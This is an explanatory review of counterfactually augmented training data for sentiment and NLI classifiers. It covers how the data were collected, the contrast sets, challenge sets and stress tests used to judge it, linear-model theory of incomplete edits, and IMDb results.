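# Do gains from counterfactually augmented training data transfer to contrast sets, challenge sets and new domains?

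## Counterfactual edits and the test sets used to judge them

Counterfactually augmented data (CAD) is training data for text classifiers, which are programs that sort pieces of text into a fixed set of labels. To create it, someone changes only a few words of a labelled example so that a different label becomes correct, then adds the new version to the training set alongside the original. The change is called a counterfactual edit, and the original is its seed example. Researchers hope that a classifier trained on such pairs will learn which words determine the label, and will therefore cope better with text unlike its training data. They have checked this with many kinds of test, but the results conflict and depend a lot on who wrote each test and from what material.

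### Two tasks and their shortcuts

Most of the experiments use either sentiment classification or natural language inference (NLI). A sentiment classifier labels a text, such as a film review, as positive or negative. For example, a review that calls the film *Election* "highly fascinating" is positive. An NLI classifier takes two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and labels the pair by whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it, or does neither (neutral). For example, the premise "Students are inside of a lecture hall" entails "Students are indoors", contradicts "Students are on the soccer field", and is neutral towards "The students are bored".

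A classifier can get many of these right for poor reasons. Some properties of a text are robust features, whose relation to the label stays the same from training to test. For example, "mind numbing" counts against a film almost anywhere. Others are spurious features, which predict the label in the training data but may not do so elsewhere. Film genre is the standard example, because it can correlate with the label without itself making a review positive or negative. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, trained simple word-weighting classifiers on reviews from the film site IMDb and found that "romantic" had become strong evidence for a positive review and "horror" for a negative one.

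They also measured how much of this leftover signal there is. From the training reviews they deleted every span that human editors had changed in order to reverse the sentiment. What remains is compatible with either label. Even so, three of the five classifiers trained on these remains scored between 57.8% and 60.2% on intact test reviews, where guessing gives 50%. (The other two, including BERT, a language model pretrained on a large body of text, stayed at about chance.)

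The shortcuts in NLI are stronger, probably because crowd workers write the hypotheses on request and fall into habits. Kaushik and colleagues found that a classifier given only the hypothesis, which is not enough to do the task, reached 69.0% accuracy on the Stanford NLI dataset (SNLI), compared with 34.7% for always giving the most common answer. For example, workers often use "not" when writing contradictions, so a model may answer "contradiction" whenever the word appears.

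Another shortcut is word overlap. A model may assume that a premise entails any hypothesis made up of the premise's own words. This gives the right answer for "The banker near the judge saw the actor" and "The banker saw the actor", but not for "The doctors visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctors". In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) found 2,158 examples that support the assumption and 261 that contradict it in the training set of MultiNLI, a second large NLI dataset, which draws on several genres. Of the 261, 133 have a negation in the premise and none in the hypothesis, so a model could learn a separate rule for them without giving up the word-overlap assumption.

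### How the first CAD was collected

Kaushik and colleagues hired editors on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs. They accepted only US residents who had finished at least 500 jobs with an approval rate above 97%. Each editor received a text and a target label, and was told to make the text fit the label, keep it coherent and change nothing unnecessarily. The last instruction matters most because it keeps the film, genre and other wording the same when an editor turns a positive review negative, whereas a negative review written from scratch would differ in all three.

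For sentiment, the researchers excluded the longest fifth of the IMDb training reviews, drew 2,500 of the rest (half positive, half negative) and gave each to two editors to revise. Over four weeks, the researchers read every revision and rejected about 2%, either as spam or because the sentiment had not changed. Sixty reviews had no acceptable revision. For each of the others, the researchers kept one revision, chosen at random if there was more than one. This left 1,707 pairs for training, 245 for validation and 488 for testing.

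Editors swapped adjectives, inserted qualifiers, put scare quotes around praise to make it sarcastic, recast a fact as something the film was "supposed" to be, or changed "3 stars" to "8 stars".

NLI has three labels and two sentences, so one seed yields more edits. Some editors rewrote the hypothesis and left the premise fixed, and others did the reverse. Both groups wrote one edit for each of the two labels the seed did not have, making four edits per seed. The instructions, printed in the appendix of *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, avoided technical vocabulary and told editors to take Sentence 1 as true and ask whether Sentence 2 was then definitely true, definitely false, or possibly true. Three other workers checked every edited pair, and the researchers settled disagreements. They kept a seed only if all its edits were valid, which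 removed about 9% of the data. The training portion came to 1,666 seeds and 6,664 edits, about 8,300 examples in all. The whole project, reviews included, cost $10,778.

Such data could weaken a spurious feature by pairing it with both labels. Suppose the training set contains a negative review of a horror film and an edited, positive version of it. Both contain the word "horror", so the word doesn't predict the label within the pair. If every seed has such an edit, the correlation between genre and label cancels, along with every other correlation that runs through words the editors left alone. In the NLI data, three of the five versions of each seed share one hypothesis but have three different labels, so the hypothesis alone is a poor predictor of the label.

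Kaushik and colleagues confirmed this with a classifier that saw only hypotheses. It scored 60.2% on the SNLI test set when trained on about 8,300 ordinary SNLI pairs, and 44.0% when trained on the same amount of CAD. Because the amount of data is equal, the drop is good evidence that the edits removed a shortcut. It doesn't show what a full classifier, which sees both sentences, learns instead.

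Two further measurements from the same project bear on how far to trust a test written by the same editors. The first is the overlap between two people's edits to the same review, calculated as the number of positions both changed divided by the number either changed. The overlap averaged 25.5%, falling from 41.6% for the shortest reviews to 16.2% for the longest. So there are usually many ways to reverse a review's sentiment, and an edited review records only the one its editor chose.

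Editing also leaves traces in the style of reviews. BERT could tell original reviews from revised ones with 77.3% accuracy, where chance is 50%. In the NLI data, it did little or no better than always guessing "revised". A test set made by the same editing process as the training data shares its editing patterns and, for reviews at least, some of its style. A classifier could use either to score higher on that test set without getting better at judging sentiment in general.

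### Contrast sets

The same kind of edit can be used for evaluation alone. Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, addressed the problem that an ordinary test set shares the gaps of its training set. In SNLI, for example, the words "sleeping", "tv" and "cat" almost never appear in an entailment example, in training or in test, so a model can exploit this pattern without lowering its test score. Gardner and colleagues proposed having experts, preferably the people who built the dataset, write small variations on individual test examples.

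Let *x* be a test example, *d* a distance measure between texts and *ε* a small number. The neighbourhood of *x* is the set of all texts *x′* with *d*(*x*, *x′*) < *ε*, each paired with its correct label *y′*. A contrast set is any sample from that neighbourhood, normally chosen so that *y′* differs from the label of *x*. In practice, the experts judge what counts as a small change instead of computing *d*. They list the phenomena the dataset is supposed to test, then make edits that target them. They work without looking at a model's answers, because otherwise the edits would come to reflect that model's quirks.

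Contrast consistency is the share of contrast sets in which the model gets every member right, including the original. It can differ a good deal from accuracy. Take four film reviews, each with one edited version of opposite sentiment, which makes eight texts:

- Classifier A gets all four originals right and two of the four edits. Its accuracy is 6 out of 8, or 75%. Only two of the four pairs are fully correct, so its consistency is 50%.
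- Classifier B gets both members of one pair wrong and everything else right. Its accuracy is also 75%, and so is its consistency.
- Classifier C looks only at the genre, which the edits do not touch. It gives both members of each pair the same answer and is therefore right exactly once per pair. Its accuracy is 50% and its consistency is zero.

For IMDb, three annotators spent about 70 hours on the contrast set. BERT, trained on original reviews, scored 93.8% on the original test reviews and 84.2% on the edited ones, with a consistency of 77.8%. Given error rates of 6.2% on the originals and 15.8% on the edits, consistency could range from 78.0%, if the errors never fell on the same pair, to 84.2%, if they overlapped as much as possible. The reported value is 0.2 points below that minimum, so the three numbers probably do not come from exactly the same run. Because the value is so close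 to the minimum, when BERT failed on a pair it nearly always got one review right and the other wrong. The two reviews have opposite labels, so in those cases BERT gave the same answer before and after the edit. Classifier C fails in the same way on every pair, while BERT does so on about a fifth of them.

Models might do worse on edited reviews because the edits are harder or sloppier than the originals. Gardner and colleagues tested themselves on at least 100 original examples and as many edited ones, with nobody judging examples they had written. They scored 94.3% on the original reviews and 93.9% on the edited ones, a drop of 0.4 points, while BERT's score fell by 9.6 points. Harder or sloppier edits therefore don't seem to explain BERT's drop on sentiment. On Quoref, a reading-comprehension dataset, the human score fell by 6.8 points, so added difficulty may explain part of the model's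 15.1-point drop.

None of the ten datasets for which they wrote contrast sets is an NLI dataset in the sense used here. Two of the paper's cautions matter a great deal for CAD. First, a contrast set has "only negative predictive power". Failing it shows that the model is wrong near the seed, but passing it doesn't show that the model is right, because no annotator covers every possible edit. Second, they kept contrast sets out of training because examples of the same kind could teach the model new simple rules that happen to work. Training on CAD is close to what they avoided, especially for IMDb, where the experts edited the same 488 test reviews as Kaushik and colleagues' crowd workers to compare the two kinds of editing.

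### Templates, stress tests and adversaries

A contrast set is meant to probe the original task more thoroughly. A challenge set has a narrower purpose: it exposes one suspected weakness, or a listed set of them. HANS, the best known for NLI, is the work of McCoy and colleagues and concerns three versions of the overlap shortcut. A model may assume that a premise entails any hypothesis made of its words, or any unbroken run of its words, or any complete grammatical constituent within it. (Under the last assumption, "If the actor slept, the judge saw the artist" would entail "The actor slept".)

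For each version they wrote five sentence templates where the assumption gives the right answer and five where it gives the wrong one. They filled each template 1,000 times, for a total of 30,000 pairs. They kept the vocabulary plausible, avoiding sentences in which a book reads a student, for example. Where a template depended on a particular construction, they used only verbs that appear in that construction at least 50 times in MultiNLI's training data. Unfamiliar wording is therefore unlikely to explain a model's failures.

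HANS uses only two labels, entailment and non-entailment, and counts both "neutral" and "contradiction" as non-entailment. A model that always answers "entailment" therefore scores 50% overall, with every example right in one half and every example wrong in the other. Models trained on MultiNLI came close to doing this. Any change in training that makes a model answer "neutral" more often, for whatever reason, will raise its score on the harder, non-entailment half.

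The NLI stress tests came from an error analysis. Naik, Ravichander and colleagues (2018), in *Stress Test Evaluation for Natural Language Inference*, sampled the mistakes of the best sentence-encoding model on MultiNLI and sorted them by cause. Word overlap accounted for 29% and negation for 13%. They then wrote programs to produce examples of the main causes in bulk:

- Competence tests need actual reasoning. One replaces a word with its antonym and pairs the result with the original sentence, as in "I love the Cinderella story" and "I hate the Cinderella story". Another changes or qualifies the quantities in sentences from algebra problems.
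- Distraction tests add a phrase that is always true and so cannot alter the label. The negation test appends "and false is not true" to each hypothesis, and the word-overlap test appends "and true is true". The length test attaches the latter phrase five times to the premise.
- The noise test introduces a spelling error, such as "teh".

Programs assign the labels, so people checked some of them. At least two of three annotators agreed with the intended label on 86% of sampled antonym pairs and 91% of sampled number pairs.

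*Stress Test Evaluation of Transformer-based Models in Natural Language Understanding Tasks* (2020) illustrates the word-overlap test with the premise "Then he ran" and the hypothesis "He ran like an athlete and true is true". The extra words lower the proportion of the hypothesis that also occurs in the premise, and models tend to switch to "neutral". HANS instead keeps overlap as high as possible, which pushes models towards "entailment". Both are called word-overlap tests, but a model that simply answered "entailment" less often would score better on the hard half of HANS and worse on many of the stress-test items.

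*Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) presents CheckList, which borrows from software testing and is more a procedure and tool than a fixed test set. It covers sentiment, duplicate questions and reading comprehension, but not NLI. The tester makes a grid with capabilities (vocabulary, negation, names, order of events) as rows and three types of test as columns. A minimum functionality test is a batch of simple sentences with known labels, usually generated from a template, such as "The food is not poor". An invariance test makes a change that should not affect the answer, such as replacing Cuba with Canada in a tweet to an airline. A directional test makes a change that should move the answer in one direction or not at all. For example, adding "You are lame" must not make the predicted sentiment more positive. The last two types need no correct labels because they compare the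 model's answers before and after the change. CheckList reports a failure rate for each cell of the grid, so it can show that a model has improved on negation but got worse on names, which an average could hide.

The writers of the tests described so far decided in advance what the model might get wrong. In *Adversarial NLI* (2019), people instead write examples against a current model, looking for ones that it mislabels. After each round, the researchers set aside a new test set and train a stronger model for the next round. The resulting dataset, ANLI, has three rounds, each harder than the last. No list of phenomena guided the writing, so Williams, Thrush and Kiela (2020), in *ANLIzing the Adversarial Natural Language Inference Dataset*, had to hand-code all three development sets to find out which kinds of inference they contain. ANLI is the kind of test Gardner and colleagues wanted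 to avoid, because it is shaped by the failures of particular models. It may therefore be harder for a newer model that shares those failures than for one that does not.

The last kind of test is natural domain shift, which uses text that nobody wrote or altered to test a model. Kaushik and colleagues trained on film reviews and tested on Amazon product reviews, Yelp reviews and tweets. The idea fits NLI less well, because people do not ordinarily write pairs of premises and hypotheses. Even in MultiNLI, a crowd worker wrote each hypothesis on request. Moving from SNLI to MultiNLI therefore changes the genre of the text but keeps much of the method used to create it.

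### The tests side by side

| Data | Who writes the text | Same seeds as CAD? | Does the label flip? | What changes | Model in the loop? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAD and its edited test split | Crowd workers, by editing | Test seeds are held-out examples from the same source | Always | Whatever the editor picks: mostly evaluative wording in reviews; entities, actions, numbers and negation in NLI | No |
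| Contrast sets | Experts, by editing | For IMDb, the same 488 test reviews | Usually | Phenomena on the experts' list | No |
| HANS | Researchers, through templates | No seeds | No edit; half the pairs are entailments | Word order and syntax, with overlap kept high | No |
| NLI stress tests | Programs | No; mostly MultiNLI development examples | No for distraction and noise; competence tests build new pairs with new labels | Antonyms, numbers, added phrases, spelling | Only beforehand, when one model's errors set the topics |
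| CheckList (sentiment) | Testers, through templates and automatic changes | No; templates and airline tweets | Depends on the type of test | One capability at a time | A language model may suggest words |
| ANLI | People writing new examples | No | No edit | Whatever the current model gets wrong | Yes |
| Natural domain shift | Ordinary writers | No | No edit | Topic, vocabulary, length and style together | No |

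A gain on one row of this table may not appear on another. The first two rows both use small label-changing edits to reviews from one source, so a gain could plausibly carry over from one to the other. HANS is much less similar. Reordering is a large part of what it tests, but none of the common kinds of NLI edit that Kaushik and colleagues list consists of putting the same words in a different order. The Amazon reviews have not been edited, and a model that has learned to attend closely to the words editors often change might ignore others that are just as informative there. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2024), who trained on the same two human-edited datasets in *PairCFR*, consider this the main reason CAD does not reliably help on outside data.

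Naik and colleagues ran a similar small experiment before CAD existed. They added to the MultiNLI training data a copy of every example with the phrase "and false is not true" attached, and retrained a simple recurrent network. Its accuracy on the negation stress test, which uses the same phrase, rose from 51.4% to 68.9%, close to its 70.2% on ordinary examples. When they changed the phrase in the test to "green is not red", accuracy dropped to 49.0%. This was not CAD, because the added phrases left every label unchanged. But the network had evidently learned to ignore only the phrase it was trained on, which a test using that same phrase could not have revealed.

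## What theory predicts when only some features are edited

Pairing an example with its counterfactual edit removes the correlation between the label and everything the editor left unchanged. This does no harm if the unchanged words carry only spurious features, but the classifier also loses any robust features they carry. Researchers have derived both effects in models simple enough to solve by hand, which represent a text as a few numbers with Gaussian noise.

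### The case for editing

Kaushik, Setlur and colleagues (2020), in *Explaining the Efficacy of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, reduce a text to two numbers. One, *x*₁, is a robust feature, such as how strongly the wording praises a film (they call it the causal feature). The other, *x*₂, is a spurious feature, such as genre. A hidden common cause *z* influences both, but the label *y* depends on *x*₁ alone:

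*x*₁ = *bz* + *u*₁,  *x*₂ = *cz* + *u*₂,  *y* = *kx*₁ + *u*₃

Here *b*, *c* and *k* are constants and the *u*'s are independent Gaussian noise. *x*₂ correlates with the label because of *z*, but it adds no information about the label beyond what *x*₁ provides. A least-squares fit, which picks the weights with the smallest average squared error, therefore gives *x*₁ the weight *k* and *x*₂ the weight zero.

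This changes if *x*₁ is measured with noise. If the constants and all the variances are 1, adding measurement noise of variance 1 to *x*₁ changes the weights on *x*₁ and *x*₂ from 1 and 0 to 0.6 and 0.2. As the noise grows without limit, the weights approach 0 and 0.5. The spurious feature becomes useful because it is a second, indirect measurement of *x*₁. Kaushik, Setlur and colleagues argue that a network trained on a limited sample represents the words of a review imperfectly, which has a similar effect even though the words themselves aren't noisy.

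If an editor sets *x*₁, it no longer depends on *z*. The spurious feature then carries no information about *x*₁ or the label, so its weight is zero no matter how noisy the measurement is. If *x*₁ keeps the same variance, the weights in the example become 0.67 and 0.

In this version the features cause the label, which suits annotation because a worker reads a text before labeling it. The paper also considers the reverse, where the label causes the features. A reviewer's opinion of the film shapes *x*₁, while some other trait of the reviewer or the film, correlated with the opinion through *z*, shapes *x*₂. Because *x*₁ is now only an imperfect sign of the opinion, *x*₂ gets some weight even without measurement noise. With all constants and variances at 1, the weights on *x*₁ and *x*₂ are 0.625 and 0.125. Editing here means writing the review that would have existed if the opinion had been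 the opposite and everything else the same. This too cuts the link between *x*₂ and the label, and the weight on *x*₂ falls to zero.

Both readings therefore support CAD. They also imply that adding noise to the words editors change should hurt a model's performance on other domains more than adding noise to the remaining words, a prediction the same researchers later tested on real text. But both readings have only one robust feature, and the edit changes all of it.

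### When an edit misses a robust feature

An editor can usually change the label of a real example in several ways. *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (Joshi and He, 2021) gives an NLI premise about a lady whose two children are eating a pizza. This premise entails the hypothesis that the two children are eating something. An editor can turn the hypothesis into a contradiction by changing "eating" to "drinking" or "two" to "three". If the editor changes only the verb, every other word appears equally often with both labels, and a simple word-counting classifier learns to give those words no weight. It will miss the change from "two" to "three", which a classifier trained on ordinary data might have caught.

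They formalize this with a model in which the label causes the features. The label *y* is +1 or −1 with equal probability. Each text has robust features *x*ᵣ and spurious features *x*ₛ. Given the label, *x*ᵣ follows a Gaussian distribution with mean *yμ*ᵣ, and *x*ₛ follows one with mean *yμ*ₛ. Only the second distribution can change at test time.

The classifier is a linear score *w*ᵀ*x*, fitted to *y* by least squares on unlimited data. With *μ* standing for *μ*ᵣ and *μ*ₛ together, the best weights are

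*ŵ* = Cov(*x*, *x*)⁻¹*μ*

Suppose all features have variance 1 given the label, and *μ*ᵣ and *μ*ₛ both have length 1. Then *ŵ* = *μ*/3, so the classifier relies equally on the spurious and robust features. Nothing in the training data distinguishes them. The robust model, which ignores *x*ₛ, has weights [*μ*ᵣ/2, 0].

An edit adds a vector to the features and flips the label. Ideally it leaves *x*ₛ alone and shifts *x*ᵣ by −2*yμ*ᵣ, which moves the average from *yμ*ᵣ to −*yμ*ᵣ, the average of the opposite class. (Joshi and He define this shift as the one that maximises the probability of the new label given the text. That probability has no finite maximum, because a larger shift always raises it. The shift of −2*yμ*ᵣ is really the one that makes the edited features most likely given the new label, and the later steps need only this.)

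In a seed with label *y*, the spurious features average *yμ*ₛ. In its edit they still average *yμ*ₛ, but the label is −*y*, so their correlations with the label cancel when the seeds and edits are combined. The robust features change with the label, so they stay correlated with it. Least squares on the combined data then gives exactly the robust model, without anyone having to specify which features are spurious.

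When editors change some robust features, *x*ₑ, but not others, *x*ᵤ, the same cancellation does harm. Like the spurious features, *x*ᵤ has the same average in the seed and the edit even though the label flips. Least squares therefore gives both *x*ᵤ and the spurious features a weight of zero, and the classifier uses only *x*ₑ.

### How much do the edits have to cover?

Incomplete edits thus remove a useful feature along with a harmful one. Proposition 1 of Joshi and He gives the condition under which the loss outweighs the gain. They measure error as the average squared difference between a model's score and the robust model's score, on a test distribution where *x*ₛ is pure noise. Let *a* be the squared length of *μ*ₑ. Because *μ*ᵣ has length 1, *a* is the share of the robust signal that the edits cover, and 1 − *a* is the share they leave out.

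Without augmentation, the weights on the robust features are too small by *μ*ᵣ/6, which adds 1/18 to the error, and the spurious features have a weight of *μ*ₛ/3 that they should not have, which adds 1/9. The total is 1/6. With incomplete edits, the weights are *μ*ₑ/(1 + *a*) on the edited features and zero on the rest. Under the stated assumptions, the error comes to

(1 − *a*) / (2(1 + *a*))

This equals 1/6 when *a* = 0.5. CAD should therefore do worse than no augmentation if the edits cover less than half of the robust signal and better if they cover more.

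The paper gives a different threshold, (1 + √13)/6, or about 0.767, because of a mistake in the proof in Appendix A. The proof expands the squared error into three terms, two of which depend on the average product of *x*ₑ and *x*ᵤ. The edited and unedited features are independent given the label, but both vary with it, so their product has a nonzero average, *μ*ₑ*μ*ᵤᵀ, across the whole test distribution. The proof includes this product in the first term but sets it to zero in the last, so no consistent reading of the assumptions gives 0.767. Restoring the product to the last term changes that term from *a* to 2*a*/(1 + *a*) and the threshold to 0.5.

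| Share of robust signal edited (*a*) | Error under the stated assumptions | Error by the printed formula | Accuracy on the same test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 50.0% |
| 0.25 | 0.300 | 0.450 | 69.1% |
| 0.5 | 0.167 | 0.333 | 76.0% |
| 0.75 | 0.071 | 0.179 | 80.7% |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 84.1% |
| No augmentation | 0.167 | 0.167 | 76.0% |

The accuracy column isn't in the paper but follows from the same model. It is a useful check because accuracy depends only on the sign of the score, so scaling all the weights up or down together doesn't change it. Accuracy gives the same crossing point of 0.5.

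The error doesn't affect the mechanism, but it makes incomplete edits look worse than they are. Between 0.5 and 0.767, the proposition predicts harm where the model implies a benefit.

The 0.5 threshold also applies only when the spurious features are noise in the test data. If they keep the relation to the label that they had in training, the unaugmented classifier scores 92.1% and CAD can't score higher, even with complete edits. If the relation reverses, the unaugmented classifier falls to 50% and CAD scores higher with any *a* above zero. The CAD model scores the same in all three cases because it doesn't use *x*ₛ. Kaushik, Setlur and colleagues give a similar example, in which links between genre and sentiment in book reviews may fail for kitchen appliances yet hold for audiobooks. So either model can score higher after a natural domain shift, depending on which spurious links still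 hold in the new domain.

### The same model on edited tests

Joshi and He's proposition concerns a test without edits, but their model also yields predictions for tests made of seed-and-edit pairs. For example, at *a* = 0.5, where CAD and no augmentation tie at 76%, we can build one test by editing *x*ₑ and another by editing *x*ᵤ.

On the aligned test, which edits the same features as the training data, the CAD model still scores 76%. The unaugmented model averages 58%, with 92% on the seeds but only 24% on the edits, because most of its evidence still points to the old label. CAD appears to add 18 points, although the two models are equally good on the test without edits.

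On the unaligned test, a seed and its edit don't differ in any feature the CAD model uses, so the model gives both the same label. It scores 50% with a contrast consistency of zero, as would a classifier that uses only the genre. The unaugmented model again scores 58%. The same training set thus produces a large gain, no change or a loss, depending only on how the test is built.

A varied set of edits largely prevents this. Suppose half of the edits change *x*ₑ and the other half change *x*ᵤ, with *a* still at 0.5. Each edit is still incomplete, but both kinds of robust feature now keep half of their correlation with the label, while the spurious features lose all of theirs. The resulting classifier scores 83.4% on the test without edits, close to the robust model's 84.1%. It isn't quite the robust model because it gives the spurious features a small negative weight. The result therefore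 depends on which features the edits cover across the whole dataset, and a single edit need not change everything. This agrees with Joshi and He's conclusion that CAD needs diverse edits.

The cancellation is exact only when seeds and edits are equal in number. If edits make up a share *p* of the training examples, any feature they leave unchanged keeps 1 − 2*p* of its original correlation with the label. With 10% edits, it keeps four-fifths. A small share of CAD should therefore do little harm to unedited robust features, but it also does little to remove the spurious ones.

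### Other ways of fitting the classifier

Practitioners seldom use least squares to train text classifiers, but Fan, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Unlock the Potential of Counterfactually-Augmented Data in Out-Of-Distribution Generalization*, reach the same result with Fisher's linear discriminant. This method finds the direction along which two classes differ most relative to the spread within each. They call the effect myopia. In their analysis, the robust classifier uses both edited and unedited robust features, the classifier trained on original data also uses spurious features, and the classifier trained on CAD uses only the edited robust features.

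They compare classifiers by the cosine of the angle between their weights, which is 1 when two sets of weights point the same way. Write *E*, *U* and *S* for the squared lengths of the weights on the edited, unedited and spurious features. The cosines with the robust classifier are

original data: 1/√(1 + *S*/(*E* + *U*))  CAD: 1/√(1 + *U*/*E*)

CAD comes closer to the robust classifier when *U*/*E* is smaller than *S*/(*E* + *U*). Under Joshi and He's unit assumptions, the two cosines become 1/√2 and √*a*, which are equal at *a* = 0.5. This separate calculation supports the corrected threshold.

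Fan and colleagues also show that a weighted mixture of the two classifiers can be closer to the robust classifier than either is alone, because the original data still contain the information that CAD suppresses. At *a* = 0.5, the best mixture gives a third of the weight to the original classifier and has a cosine of 0.82 with the robust one, compared with 0.71 for each classifier alone. For this reason, they treat seeds and edits as two separate training environments and look for features that work in both.

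They use the formula to explain why CAD might help sentiment classification more than NLI. They argue that a review has relatively few robust features, so an edit tends to change most of them, whereas an NLI example has many and an edit misses most. This is plausible, but nobody has counted the features. Two editors' changes to the same review also overlap little, which suggests that a single edit misses many robust features in reviews too.

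Networks normally train on cross-entropy loss, which is higher the less probability the model gives the correct label. Qiu and colleagues sketch the argument for this loss in a one-layer classifier. A seed and its edit share their untouched features, so any weight on those features moves both scores in the same direction, which helps one member of the pair and hurts the other. If the edited features contribute +2 to the seed's score and −2 to the edit's, the total loss is 0.25 when the untouched features contribute nothing and 0.36 when they add 1 to both scores. Training on such pairs therefore pushes the contribution of the untouched features towards zero, as least squares does.

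Qiu and colleagues propose adding a contrastive loss, which pulls together the internal representations of texts with the same label and pushes apart those of texts with different labels. The model then has to separate each text from unrelated texts with the other label, as well as from its own edited version. Since unrelated texts also differ in features the editor didn't change, the loss encourages the model to use those features again.

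### Editors who guess the context

The problem described so far is that editors change too few robust features. Mouli, Zhou and Ribeiro (2022), in *Bias Challenges in Counterfactual Data Augmentation*, find a related problem with the opposite kind of edit, which changes a spurious feature and keeps the label. These edits should teach a model to give the same answer whatever the value of the spurious feature. *Data Augmentations for Improved (Large) Language Model Generalization* (2023) analyses a similar setting, in which the label has a spurious correlation with a known attribute that may change arbitrarily at test time.

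Mouli and colleagues give the example of a classifier that predicts whether a product review is helpful. The reviewer's sentiment is spurious for this task. Ninety percent of the reviewers are straightforward and write in a positive tone if they like the product and a negative tone if they don't. The other 10% are sarcastic and write in a positive tone about products they dislike and a neutral tone about products they like.

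Suppose an editor has to reverse the sentiment of a helpful review with a positive tone. The result should have a negative tone if the writer was straightforward and a neutral one if the writer was sarcastic. Full augmentation would include both versions, teaching the classifier to treat positive, negative and neutral reviews alike. An editor who always assumes the writer was straightforward is right nine times in ten, but produces only the negative version. The classifier could then still learn to treat a neutral tone as a sign that a review is unhelpful.

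They call any person or program that edits in this way a context-guessing machine. They prove that the invariance such edits impose is never stronger than the intended one and can be strictly weaker. The proof includes a small example in which *X* = *Z* + 2*U*. The spurious feature *Z* is −1 or 1 with equal probability, and *U* is −1 or 1 with probability 0.4 each and 0 with probability 0.2. *X* can then be −3, −1, 1 or 3.

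Suppose an editor sees *X* = 1. Either *Z* = 1 and *U* = 0, or *Z* = −1 and *U* = 1, and the second case is twice as likely. Changing *Z* changes *X* to −1 in the first case and to 3 in the second. Full augmentation includes both edits. Together with the edits for the other values of *X*, they link all four values, so the classifier has to treat them alike. An editor who always picks the likelier case links 1 only with 3 and, by symmetry, −1 only with −3. The classifier may then still treat 1 and −1 differently, even though a change in *Z* alone can turn one into the other.

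The theorem doesn't strictly cover CAD, whose edits are meant to change the label, but human editors could make the same mistake there. Someone who takes every positive review as sincere will usually replace praise with complaint, so the pairs contain little irony. Some of the editors who revised the IMDb reviews did use sarcasm, so irony isn't entirely missing from that dataset. Mouli and colleagues recommend suggesting contexts to editors, either by sampling them according to their probability or going through all the likely ones. They give a proof and examples but no experiment on real text.

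### From the linear model to real text

These analyses show how correct, minimal edits can improve a classifier on the features they change and damage it on those they leave unchanged. Careful editing doesn't remove the problem, since the edits in Joshi and He's model contain no mistakes. It is much harder to say how large the effect is in a real classifier.

One reason is that a linear model adds up evidence, while NLI labels often don't depend on a sum. A single mismatch, such as "three" children instead of "two", can rule out entailment even if everything else matches. In Joshi and He's model with *a* = 0.5, the supposedly robust classifier scores 84% on seeds but only 50% on incompletely edited examples, because the edited and unedited features support opposite labels and cancel out. People can easily label the "three children" example. The proposition therefore measures error against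 an ideal classifier that would itself fail on many CAD examples. Fan and colleagues concede that they ignored interactions between features and that their assumptions are "too idealistic".

*Competency Problems* (2021) instead assumes that in language understanding, no single feature on its own should carry information about the label. This applies even to the word "amazing", although it may well correlate with positive sentiment in a random sample of real reviews. If this is right, the goal should be to learn how features combine, not to give each robust feature a fixed weight of its own.

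The theory also differs from practice in how the model is trained. The least-squares results describe the best weights on unlimited data, whereas a pretrained network starts with representations learned from much other text and then trains briefly on a few thousand examples. The pairs push the network to ignore unedited features, but it may stop well short of ignoring them, so it could keep using a robust feature it already represents. Pretraining might also leave in place a spurious feature that the linear model would drop.

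Finally, nobody can measure *a* on a real dataset, because that would require a complete list of the robust features and a measure of how informative each is about the label. Researchers therefore can't use the 0.5 threshold to determine whether a particular set of 1,707 edited reviews covers enough of those features. Kaushik, Setlur and colleagues acknowledge a similar gap between messy text and the neatly separated variables in their model, which they regard as a source of hypotheses to test. Joshi and He also use their model mainly to motivate experiments, in which they sort real edits by type, train on one type and test on the others.

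## Results on test sets built by the same kind of editing

The most direct way to test CAD is to set some of the edited examples aside and score the trained classifier on them. CAD usually raises scores on such tests, sometimes by more than 40 points. But when the training and test edits come from the same people following the same instructions, a classifier can gain either by getting better at the task or by learning how those people edit.

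### Edited film reviews

Kaushik and colleagues trained five kinds of classifier on the IMDb reviews. Two of them, a support vector machine (SVM) and naive Bayes, weigh individual words. The Bi-LSTM, a network that reads a review in both directions, learns only from the training reviews, while ELMo and BERT were pretrained on other text. Each cell below gives the percentage correct on the original test reviews, then on their edited versions.

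| Training reviews | SVM | Naive Bayes | Bi-LSTM | ELMo | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,707 originals | 80.0 / 51.0 | 74.9 / 47.3 | 79.3 / 55.7 | 81.9 / 66.7 | 87.4 / 82.2 |
| 1,707 edits | 58.3 / 91.2 | 50.9 / 88.7 | 62.5 / 89.1 | 63.8 / 82.0 | 80.4 / 90.8 |
| Both together (CAD) | 83.7 / 87.3 | 86.1 / 91.2 | 81.5 / 92.0 | 85.0 / 92.0 | 88.5 / 95.1 |
| About 3,400 originals | 85.1 / 54.3 | 82.4 / 48.2 | 80.4 / 59.6 | 82.4 / 61.1 | 90.2 / 86.1 |
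| About 19,000 originals | 87.8 / 60.9 | 84.3 / 42.8 | 86.3 / 68.0 | 86.5 / 64.3 | 93.2 / 88.3 |
| 19,000 originals and 1,707 edits | 87.8 / 76.2 | 85.2 / 48.4 | 88.7 / 79.5 | 88.3 / 84.6 | 93.2 / 93.9 |

The third and fourth rows use the same amount of data. On edited reviews, CAD beats the size-matched baseline by 9 points for BERT and by 31 to 43 points for the other four models. On original reviews, CAD ranges from 1.7 points worse to 3.7 points better. Kaushik and colleagues write that models trained on originals alone do slightly better on original reviews, but in their table this holds only for the SVM and BERT. With 488 test reviews, an accuracy near 90% has a margin of error of about 2.7 points, so these small differences don't establish that CAD hurts or helps on original reviews.

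Naive Bayes trained only on original reviews scores below chance on edited reviews, and training it on 19,000 originals lowers its score further. An edited review keeps most of the original's words but has the opposite label, so whatever those words suggested about the original's label is wrong for the edited version. BERT's accuracy drops much less. Kaushik and colleagues think this may be because its pretraining text included cases where the spurious patterns did not hold.

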